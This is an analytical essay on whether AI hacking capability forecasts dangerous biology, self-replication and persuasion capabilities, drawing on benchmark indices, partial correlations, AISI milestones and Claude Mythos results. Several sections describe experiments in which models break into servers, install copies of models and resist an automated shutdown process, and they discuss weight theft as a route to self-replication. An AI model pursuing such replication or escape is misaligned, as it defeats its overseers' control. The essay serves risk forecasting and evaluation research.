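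Most of the agreement therefore remains. This supports the deep explanation less than it seems to, because models from the same month also differ in size, and larger models tend to score higher on everything. In Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the dominant factor in scores on a large public leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size.

A larger and more recent study leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning-effort settings) from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the study's twelve benchmarks. Adjusting for release date cut the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

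### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened. He grouped models by release period and ran the analysis separately on each group's scores on four benchmarks. The leading component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He thinks developers are now producing different kinds of intelligence rather than more of one kind.

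That last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically. When he pooled the models and added them one by one in order of release, the leading component never fell below 90 per cent. Shared growth would produce this result, because models released around the same time differ much less than a 2023 model differs from a 2025 one. If models have become more specialised, a general score predicts biology capability less well than it used to, and cyber scores could add more to the prediction.

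A 2026 extension of Epoch's index accounts for specialisation by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and answering questions like those in older benchmarks. These four scores predict missing benchmark results better than a single score does. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry are among the benchmarks that best define the scientific ability, while long software tasks help to define the agentic one. However, only about 6 per cent of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

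Hacking is presumably an agentic task. If so, hacking scores may correlate only loosely with scores on written virology questions, which test a different ability. They could correlate much more closely with scores on biology tasks that a model carries out on a computer, using software tools over many steps. How well cyber capability predicts biology capability may therefore depend on the kind of biology test.

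Zhu tested whether extra dimensions are useful for predicting benchmark scores. Four of his benchmarks cover paid professional work and multi-step tool use. By the usual statistical rule, they did not form a separate factor. He then hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81 per cent. Release timing and scale alone explained 46 per cent.

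The improvement from 77 to 81 per cent was statistically reliable with the linear methods that fitted best, although it reversed with methods based on decision trees. So a single number leaves out some real information, but not much. Zhu's twelve tests did not cover hacking or dangerous biology. The same design would suit cyber very well, because a researcher could hide the biology scores, predict them from a general index, then add the cyber scores and see whether the predictions improved.

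### SecureBio's index and its chart

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on several tests relevant to biological risk into one number. The tests range from helping with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio calculates the index in the same way as Epoch's general index and publishes it on a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies over more than three years.

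Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88 per cent and a model one unit below it 12 per cent. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

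The index's main advantage is that it lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. It can also keep rising after an old benchmark has saturated. But it assumes that one number describes a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted at software repair and worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

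The scale is arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale to some reference point. A biology index and a cyber index made this way have different scales, so a model with a cyber score of 150 and a biology score of 140 isn't necessarily worse at biology.

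In its article on the "Bio Mythos" moment, SecureBio charts the relationship between cyber and biological capabilities and infers that "the same story will unfold in biology". The text accompanying the chart doesn't give the source of the cyber scores, the number of models or the strength of the relationship. But even a very strong relationship wouldn't support the inference. If the models came out over several years, the two scores could be strongly related simply because both rose over that time. The relationship also wouldn't show which capability came first, or whether general capability explains both.

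SecureBio's practical advice is still sound despite this criticism. Its index shows biological capability rising, which is reason enough to prepare whether or not cyber capability rose first.

### Refusals

Another problem with biology scores is that many models refuse to answer. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards, but says the overall trend is still upward even when refusals count against a model.

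Refusals can greatly lower a model's score on a test. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's content filter switched off, on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. The model refused 0.1 per cent of the questions and scored 64.7 per cent. On the same test, GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent and Claude Opus 4 over 90 per cent. If refusals counted as wrong answers, three models as skilled as the early GPT-5.5 but with these refusal rates would score about 65, 42 and 6 per cent.

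SecureBio therefore also reports scores on only the questions that a model answered. On that basis, both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 beat the early GPT-5.5. But models don't refuse at random. Opus 4 probably answered the less hazardous questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Refusals are also hard to separate from answers, because the early GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help and then gave a partly correct solution.

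Counting refusals as failures can change which model ranks first. LatchBio, a biology data company, tested 22 combinations of model and agent software on 111 problems about the function of biological sequences and structures. Claude Opus 5 led on one measure of success with 50.3 per cent, but Grok 4.6 led with 44.1 per cent when refusals counted as failures.

Companies have very different policies on what their models should refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. On prompts that SecureBio thinks a public model should decline, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious models. With differences that large, an index that counts refusals as failures measures company policy as well as skill.

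Refusals could distort the correlation between cyber and biology scores in either direction. If a company blocks both hacking and pathogen questions, both of its scores fall, which creates a correlation unrelated to skill. Blocking only the pathogen questions could hide a real correlation. The best data would come from models without safeguards, which outsiders rarely get to test.

Saturation also makes biology scores less informative, because many questions no longer distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a question-by-question analysis for the research institute RAND. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult questions that should matter most for real risks, so a comparison with cyber should give those questions the most weight.

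### Taking general capability out

Statisticians have a standard way to ask whether two measures are connected beyond what a third one explains. Call the correlation between cyber and biology scores r_CB, between cyber and general capability r_CG, and between biology and general capability r_BG. The partial correlation is

r_CB·G = (r_CB − r_CG · r_BG) / √((1 − r_CG²)(1 − r_BG²))

If general capability were the only link between cyber and biology scores, their correlation would be r_CG · r_BG. The formula subtracts this product from the actual correlation and rescales the remainder.

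As an invented example, suppose cyber and biology scores correlate at 0.80, cyber and general capability at 0.90, and biology and general capability at 0.85. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between cyber and biology. Dividing the remaining 0.035 by √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15. The cyber score alone appears to account for 64 per cent of the variation in biology scores, but it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation that general capability leaves unexplained.

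The result is also sensitive to small errors in the correlation between cyber and biology. At a correlation of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.37, and at 0.75 it would be −0.07. Errors of 0.05 are common in samples of a few dozen models.

Two of the three correlations have been measured, though the figures are old. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general score for 26 chat models from twelve benchmarks and compared it with multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 0.875 for biology and 0.86 for cyber. (They reported these as negative numbers because they scored more hazardous knowledge as less safe.) Training compute correlated with the test results about as strongly, at 0.91 for biology and 0.86 for cyber.

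If general capability were the only link between cyber and biology knowledge, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the two. But the figures are mathematically consistent with any correlation from 0.51 to almost 1, so we can't use them to determine whether there is a further link. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which inflates correlations in the same way as a wide range of dates. And a model that can pick the right answer to a question about malware may not be able to break into a computer system.

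### Why the test is easy to get wrong

A partial correlation comes out too high if the general index is an imperfect measure of general capability, as every index is. Suppose cyber and biology each correlate at 0.90 with true general capability and have no other connection. They then correlate with each other at 0.81, and their true partial correlation is zero. But if the index correlates at 0.95 with true general capability, which would be excellent, the formula gives 0.29. An imperfect index alone could therefore easily produce a partial correlation larger than the 0.15 in the example above.

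The correlation that remains after removing general capability comes out too low if the general index includes the scores being tested. Krakauer subtracted the leading component of his five benchmarks from those same benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He sees this as evidence of specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But subtracting a roughly equal-weighted average of five scores from each score leaves remainders that sum to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five scores, this alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. The pattern among the pairs may still mean something, since the remainders for harder mathematics and science were positively correlated (0.59), as were those for simple arithmetic and coding (0.53). A study of cyber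 and biology can avoid the problem by building its general index from other tests.

*SkillEval* (2026) shows a good way to handle both problems, although it studies ordinary skills. It estimates how well a language model has mastered each of many skills, then checks whether these estimates predict accuracy on new questions after controlling for overall accuracy. The average partial correlation over 41 skills was 0.35, but shuffling which questions belonged to which skill still gave 0.22. Controlling for accuracy on each of five benchmarks lowered the unshuffled correlation to about 0.14 and the shuffled one to roughly zero. Controlling for accuracy on 38 narrower subtasks lowered the unshuffled correlation to 0.02. A positive partial correlation between cyber and biology would need the same checks, because much of it might disappear under a better control.

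### A test that nobody has run

No published study appears to have calculated a partial correlation between hacking and dangerous biology scores, or tested whether current cyber scores predict later biology scores after controlling for general capability, so the value of *c* in the earlier forecasting equation is unknown. One reason is that the scores are scattered. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, says that earlier evaluations come from single companies, cover single capabilities, or report separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile of a model.

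The data are becoming available, since SecureBio has biology scores for many models and Epoch AI now has a cyber index. The earlier idea was to check the successors of strong hacking models. A researcher could do this for every model by pairing it with the next one from the same developer, which would also control for some differences in training and refusal policy.

Such a study would need many models to detect a weak correlation. Nine developers supplying six pairs each would give 54 pairs. With a partial correlation of 0.15, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.40, even if the pairs were independent, which pairs from the same developer are not. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 350 pairs. But 54 pairs would be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.5, and a much weaker link would be of little use as a warning.

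## The order in which capabilities reached expert level

Models reached expert level in biology before cyber, going by the dates in the best record, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023 and published the trends in December 2025. Models overtook people with doctorates on written biology questions in early 2024, but no model completed an expert-level hacking task until 2025. Whether cyber scores help to predict biology scores is still unknown.

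### The dated milestones

| When | Milestone | Test | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Biology questions | Over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of software tools and general knowledge | Experts' average of 38 per cent |
| Mid-2024 | Laboratory troubleshooting | Open-ended questions about things that commonly go wrong in experiments | Experts' average of 44 per cent in biology |
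| Late 2024 | Workable protocols | Three long writing tasks, which language models grade out of ten | A score of at least five |
| Mid-2025 | Troubleshooting from images | Questions with pictures, such as a contaminated dish or an instrument reading | Experts' averages of 42, 48 and 64 per cent on three tasks |
| 2025 | First expert-level cyber task | Hands-on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in code | Any task that normally takes ten years' experience |
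| Summer 2025 | Replication components | Eleven of the twenty RepliBench tasks | None; success rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 |

Models kept improving after they passed the biologists. By late 2025, the best models scored about 61 per cent on biology questions, compared with about 38 per cent for the experts. On troubleshooting, the best scored about 83 per cent to the experts' 44, and every leading model that AISI tested beat the experts.

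Cyber capability was at a much earlier stage. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 9 per cent in late 2023. In a simulated network with nine flags, they increasingly captured the easiest of the first three but rarely the other two of those three. A forecaster who waited for expert-level hacking before worrying about biology would have started worrying about a year after models reached expert level on written biology questions.

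### Whether the standards are comparable

The table's standard for cyber is probably easier to meet than its standard for biology, because cyber requires completing only one task from the hardest tier, while biology requires beating the experts' average on a whole set of questions. AISI's report gives no average score for human hackers, so we can't apply the biology standard to cyber directly. But models would probably have failed it in 2025, when the best of them still failed half the tasks meant for someone with less than a year's experience. A stricter cyber standard would therefore increase biology's lead.

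Two other problems would reduce it. First, the biology baseline may be too low. The questions range widely, so most specialists will have faced many outside their own field. The panel also included people without doctorates whom AISI considered equivalent, for example because they had worked in biosecurity policy for at least four years.

The best biology score rose from about 38 per cent in early 2024 to about 61 per cent in the autumn of 2025, or a little over one point a month. Assuming steady progress, which is a simplification, models would have passed a stronger panel that scored 50 per cent around the end of 2024, still before the first expert-level cyber task. If the panel had scored 55 per cent, models would have passed it around the middle of 2025, and the order would be unclear.

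The other problem is that hacking scores depend on the software around the model. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup needed about 13 per cent as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. With more work of this kind, an earlier model might have completed an expert-level task. Written questions leave less room for such gains.

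### Knowing and doing

A bigger difficulty is that the early biology tests measure what a model knows, while the cyber tests measure what it can do. Cyber has written tests too, and models did well on them long before they could hack. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores for 21 configurations of 18 models, some of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All 21 scored at least 74.5 per cent on CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 questions about cybersecurity, but the highest score on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, was ten solved.

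The gap between answering questions and solving challenges is widest in small models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83 per cent of the CyberMetric questions correctly but solved none of the challenges. Claude Sonnet 4 did only moderately better on the questions, at 94.6 per cent, but solved nine challenges. If AISI had used written questions for cyber, as it did for biology, it might also have dated expert-level cyber capability to 2024 or earlier.

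*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same split between knowledge and action across domains. It tested 13 models on hazardous science, hacking and autonomy. The hazardous science scores, which combine chemistry, biology and nuclear topics, ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hacking and autonomy scores varied much more. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, knew about as much hazardous science as the others but was much worse at acting on its own and at exploiting security flaws.

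Huang and colleagues think this is because hazardous facts are widely available in the text that all large models train on, while long plans and reliable execution are harder to learn. Whatever the reason, cyber scores can't help much in predicting knowledge that nearly every model already has. In biology, they could at most help predict what models can do, such as carrying out long plans reliably.

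### Biology tasks on a computer

Biology done on a computer is a fairer comparison with hacking. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) gave eight models software tools and three such tasks: designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and a more sensitive design problem with possible harmful uses. A program checked the answers. The human baseline came from biologists who had doctorates or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

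All eight models beat the median biologist on all three tasks, leaving aside the questions they refused. The biologists' average scores were 33 per cent for DNA design, 20 per cent for the robot task and 22 per cent for the sensitive problem. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA design in all ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot task. Models were weakest on the sensitive problem, which has no published method. Three of the newest models refused it completely.

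These results are weaker than "better than expert biologists" suggests. Between nine and thirteen people attempted each task, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. A biologist working with a programmer might have scored much higher. But the robot task at least reflects a practical skill. In three laboratory trials, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a script for the robot, a person reported any error messages to the model, and the robot assembled the right DNA each time.

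Claude Sonnet 4, one of the eight models, came out in May 2025 and refused nothing. This suggests that models could beat this baseline at roughly the time AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task, although the testers may have got more out of Sonnet 4 in 2026 than anyone could have at its release. Models did less well in AISI's own tests. According to its late-2025 report, they could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

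Computational biology seems to have reached expert level around the same time as cyber, and which came first depends on the test. This fits the idea that AI reaches expert level sooner in skills that a program can check more easily, since a program can check the tasks in *ABC-Bench*. It fits less well with the idea that cyber gives early warning, because little or no time separated the two.

### Growth rates

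Growth rates depend much less than milestone dates on where testers set the threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures growth in cyber capability using time horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. The tasks include taking programs apart to find out how they work and breaking into websites. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

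A doubling time of *d* months converts into yearly growth as follows:

growth in a year = 2^(12/d)

| Horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, from METR's data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Models need three doublings to get from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. These take two years at the slower of the two cyber estimates and about 14 months at the faster one.

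Progress may not have sped up quite that much. The earlier estimate appears to draw on models from early 2023 onwards, whereas the later one starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length. If progress was faster in the recent period, dropping the older models would make it look like a sudden acceleration. However, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, which understates what the new ones can do.

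AISI calculated the software doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. It is very close to the later cyber figure, which ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, so the choice of models alone could account for the difference. Some of the agreement is expected because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, but most of them don't involve it, and AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill.

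If the cyber and software horizons keep growing at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, and anyone who knows one horizon can calculate the other. Cyber then adds nothing to a forecast that already uses software. It might even lag behind software. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cyber horizon is always a quarter of the software horizon and both double every 4.5 months. Cyber then reaches any given length two doublings, or nine months, after software does, which would make software the leading indicator.

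Even if time horizons in cyber and software were equal, the danger would not be, because an hour of hacking has different consequences from an hour of debugging. Governments therefore have good reason to measure cyber capability for its own sake. As a signal about other capabilities, it is useful mainly when its trend diverges from that of software. This may have happened in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier cyber trends.

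We can't make the same comparison with biology, because AISI reports its biology results relative to expert scores, not as time horizons. AISI notes that METR found similar growth in mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use, but none of these involves laboratory work.

### Replication contains hacking

Of the capabilities on the list, autonomous replication looks most like it follows cyber, but replication, hacking and software skills could easily all have improved together as models got better at working on a computer. Models' success rate on the component tasks of replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent between early 2023 and summer 2025, while they were also getting much better at hacking. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose over much the same period, from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent in mid-2025.

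Replication also has a more direct connection with cyber. The RepliBench tasks that AISI tracks cover four stages:

- Obtaining the model's weights. If nobody has given the model permission, this is data theft, which is a cyber skill.
- Obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it. This involves opening accounts and passing identity checks, so it is closer to commerce or fraud than to hacking.
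- Installing a working copy on the new machine. This is ordinary system administration, which hackers also need.
- Keeping access to that machine. Intruders have to do this as well, and security specialists treat it as a standard part of an attack.

About half of the list therefore consists of cyber capabilities under other labels. The models AISI tested in 2025 were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access, so capability came first in the stage that involves the least hacking.

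Shared content like this produces a correlation by itself. Suppose a cyber test averages *m* skills, a replication test averages *n* skills, and *k* skills appear in both. If the skills are unrelated to each other and vary equally, the correlation between the two test scores is

r = k / √(m · n)

With four skills in each test and two in common, this gives a correlation of 2/√16, or 0.5. The correlation comes entirely from the two shared skills, which raise both scores at the same time when they improve. Cyber skills don't predict any of the other replication skills here. A correlation of 0.5 would look like support for cyber as a warning sign, but it would provide no advance notice.

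If replication requires hacking and models master hacking before the other steps, a forecaster could use hacking skill as a leading indicator of replication, much as building permits are used to forecast construction. But replication doesn't always require hacking, since a model could rent a server, and the forecaster would also have to know how long models take to learn the remaining steps.

### The same models on hacking and replication

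A cleaner test measures replication without requiring any hacking. Shanghai AI Lab ran one on the same 21 configurations it had tested on CyBench. The model ran as a service on a computer cluster and had to cope with heavy demand, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. It already had the permissions it needed to do this.

Models' hacking ability often did not match their ability to replicate. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most hacking challenges, 25 per cent, but completed the replication task in only half of its runs. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 7.5 per cent of the challenges and completed the replication task in every run.

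*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, made the task harder. An automatic process kept shutting the copies down, and the model had to set itself up separately, where that process couldn't reach it. Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, and o4-mini's fell from 90 per cent to zero, although it was one of the best models at hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 70 per cent, with its extended reasoning switched off.

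The published scores are enough to calculate a correlation between hacking and replication, which neither report gives. They are also enough to calculate the partial correlation from the last section, controlling for either a plain average of the eleven general benchmarks in the 2025 report or one of those benchmarks, GAIA. GAIA's 165 questions require a model to browse the web, process files and use tools over several steps.

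| Correlation between hacking and replication | Simpler replication task | Harder replication task |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Controlling for the general average | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| Controlling for GAIA | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Hacking ability seems to predict replication reasonably well before we control for general capability. Controlling for it removes the whole connection on the simpler replication task but leaves a fair amount on the harder one, which is what one would expect if hacking tests measure an ability to act over many steps that most general benchmarks miss. But GAIA measures that ability equally well, and once we know a model's GAIA score, its hacking score adds nothing to the prediction. This suggests that forecasters need a good test of agents, which doesn't have to be a test of hacking.

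I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure here.

With 21 configurations, the 95 per cent interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.04 to 0.72. Some models appear twice, many configurations scored 100 per cent on the simpler task, and many scored zero on the harder one. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The figures still show how much the answer depends on the choice of control, which is a reason to distrust any claim based on the uncontrolled correlation.

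### Replication results from 2026

Newer experiments join hacking and copying into one task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, asked models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Success rose quickly from one release to the next, not counting runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Release | Working copy installed |
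|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 per cent |

All of these models broke into the server at high rates, including those that rarely or never installed a copy. Hacking therefore came before replication here, and this is the clearest case of cyber leading another capability. Claude went from rarely to usually completing the whole task in about nine months. But the order follows partly from the task, since a model couldn't install anything until it had broken in. The flaws were also easy to exploit and the servers had no defences, so hacking was probably the easier part.

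Among the open-weight models, the hacking rate was a poor guide to success at replication. Qwen3.6-35B took full control of the server in 81 per cent of its runs but installed a working copy in only 13 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 58 per cent of runs and installed a copy in 33 per cent. After a successful break-in, the 35B model therefore went on to install a copy about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for the 27B model. Each model had only a few dozen runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but ranking these two by hacking skill would have put them in the wrong order for replication skill.

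Only the open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install a Qwen model instead. To copy itself, either would first have to steal its weights from its developer, which is much harder than any hacking in this experiment. Cyber skill could therefore still be what limits self-replication in the most capable models, even though it wasn't the limit here.

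Researchers still disagree about how close any model is to replicating in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as speculative because the two 2025 studies it weighs conflict. One had models carry out a few connected steps and found weak signs of the ability. The other, the original RepliBench study, tested many separate tasks and found that models fell short. Neither had a model acquire resources, avoid detection and keep spreading without help. The 2026 experiment addresses part of this limitation by connecting the break-in to the copying, but its copies didn't have to pay for their servers or survive an administrator trying to remove them.

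## Whether other capabilities jumped along with cyber in Claude Mythos

Cyber capability is hard to separate from general progress by comparing many models, but in April 2026 it rose sharply in one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the cause of that rise also drives other dangerous capabilities, Mythos should also have been much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at biology, AI research and persuasion. If cyber is a leading indicator, those capabilities should have risen in the next models.

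### How large the cyber jump was

AISI has six hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from about the same time, always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Because the two models failed so rarely on the longest tasks, AISI can't tell how far above the earlier trend they are.

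Mythos also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, neither of which has active defenders. It took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It took over the industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. In April, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

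Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, after Anthropic's partners began searching their own software with Mythos. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a bigger search would find more flaws with any good model. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

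The difference in writing exploits is much clearer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Almost all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the total partly reflects one achievement repeated many times. But Mythos still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

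### Trend or break

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that there had been no sudden jump. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93. He also cited the history of bug finding with AI. An AI system found an unknown flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, researchers using AI found 15 in open-source projects in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer.

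Neither part concerns exploits, so Meserole and Epoch could both be right. Software repair and bug finding may have stayed near their trends while exploit writing rose well above its own. Time horizons for software tasks give this some support. AISI calculates that adding Mythos to METR's results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, although METR's tests are unreliable for models this strong.

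In the spring, AISI couldn't say whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend, which makes an isolated break seem less likely.

### The same model in other fields

Anthropic tested Mythos and Opus 4.6 on many of the same tasks. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare, because going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the failures, while going from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth of them. The table therefore includes the change in the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate). For example, going from 67 to 83 per cent raises the odds from 2.03 to 4.88, a factor of 2.4.

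Most of the figures come from the system card. The figures for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, come from Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), except Mythos's exact scores, which come from The Decoder.

| Field | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
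| Coding | SWE-bench Pro, a harder software repair test | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| General science | GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 57.4% | 1.4 |
| Biology | Bioinformatics problems that experts solved | 77.4% | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| Biology | Bioinformatics problems that experts failed to solve | 23.5% | 29.6% | 1.4 |
| Biology | Reading figures in biology papers | 58.5% | 79.7% | 2.8 |
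| AI research | Writing a compiler that passes complex tests | 65.8% | 77.2% | 1.8 |
| Persuasion | Simulated campaign to suppress voting | 54.4% | 59.5% | 1.2 |
| Persuasion | Simulated campaign to divide a society | 33.7% | 42.1% | 1.4 |

These ratios are only a rough guide, because the same gain in capability changes the odds more on some tests than on others. Still, the odds roughly tripled in coding and rose by less than 50% on most of the biology and persuasion tests. The exception in biology was reading figures, probably because Mythos got better at reading charts in general. It improved even more on charts from other sciences.

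From Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the odds of reproducing a known flaw rose somewhat less than the odds of success in coding. The odds of writing an exploit in the Firefox test rose much more, by over 300-fold if both models had 250 attempts, as in the version Anthropic now uses. The only comparable jump was in mathematical proofs, where Mythos scored 97.6 per cent on an olympiad paper and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3. GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2, so Anthropic was mostly catching up there.

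The claim that Mythos solved about a third of a very hard set of biology problems comes from the bioinformatics test. Specialists wrote 99 questions with objective answers, such as which virus had infected a patient, and up to five experts tried each one. For 23 of the questions, no expert found the answer. Each model tried those 23 five times, making 115 attempts. Mythos succeeded in about 34 of them and Opus 4.6 in about 27. With so few questions, a difference of seven could easily be chance.

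Many of the successes were also hard to repeat. Of the hard problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five tries, it solved 44 per cent only once or twice, and Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Mythos. Opus 4.6 could already solve problems that had defeated a panel of specialists, so this ability, though impressive, was not new in Mythos.

### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Anthropic also ran a trial in which people with doctorates in biology had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. People using Mythos got an average of 4.3 wrong, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Some of that difference is probably noise, because each group had only ten to twelve members and people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 wrong, fewer than those using Opus 4.6.

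Nobody wrote a protocol without a critical mistake. But a simple calculation suggests how quickly that could change. If mistakes at the 18 points were independent and equally likely, the chance of a flawless protocol with an average of *f* mistakes would be

(1 − f/18)^18

| Average number of critical mistakes | Chance of a flawless protocol |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
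| 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 36% |

Real mistakes are not independent, so the exact percentages don't matter. But someone who counted only flawless protocols would see almost nothing for years and then a sudden leap, even though the average number of mistakes had been falling steadily.

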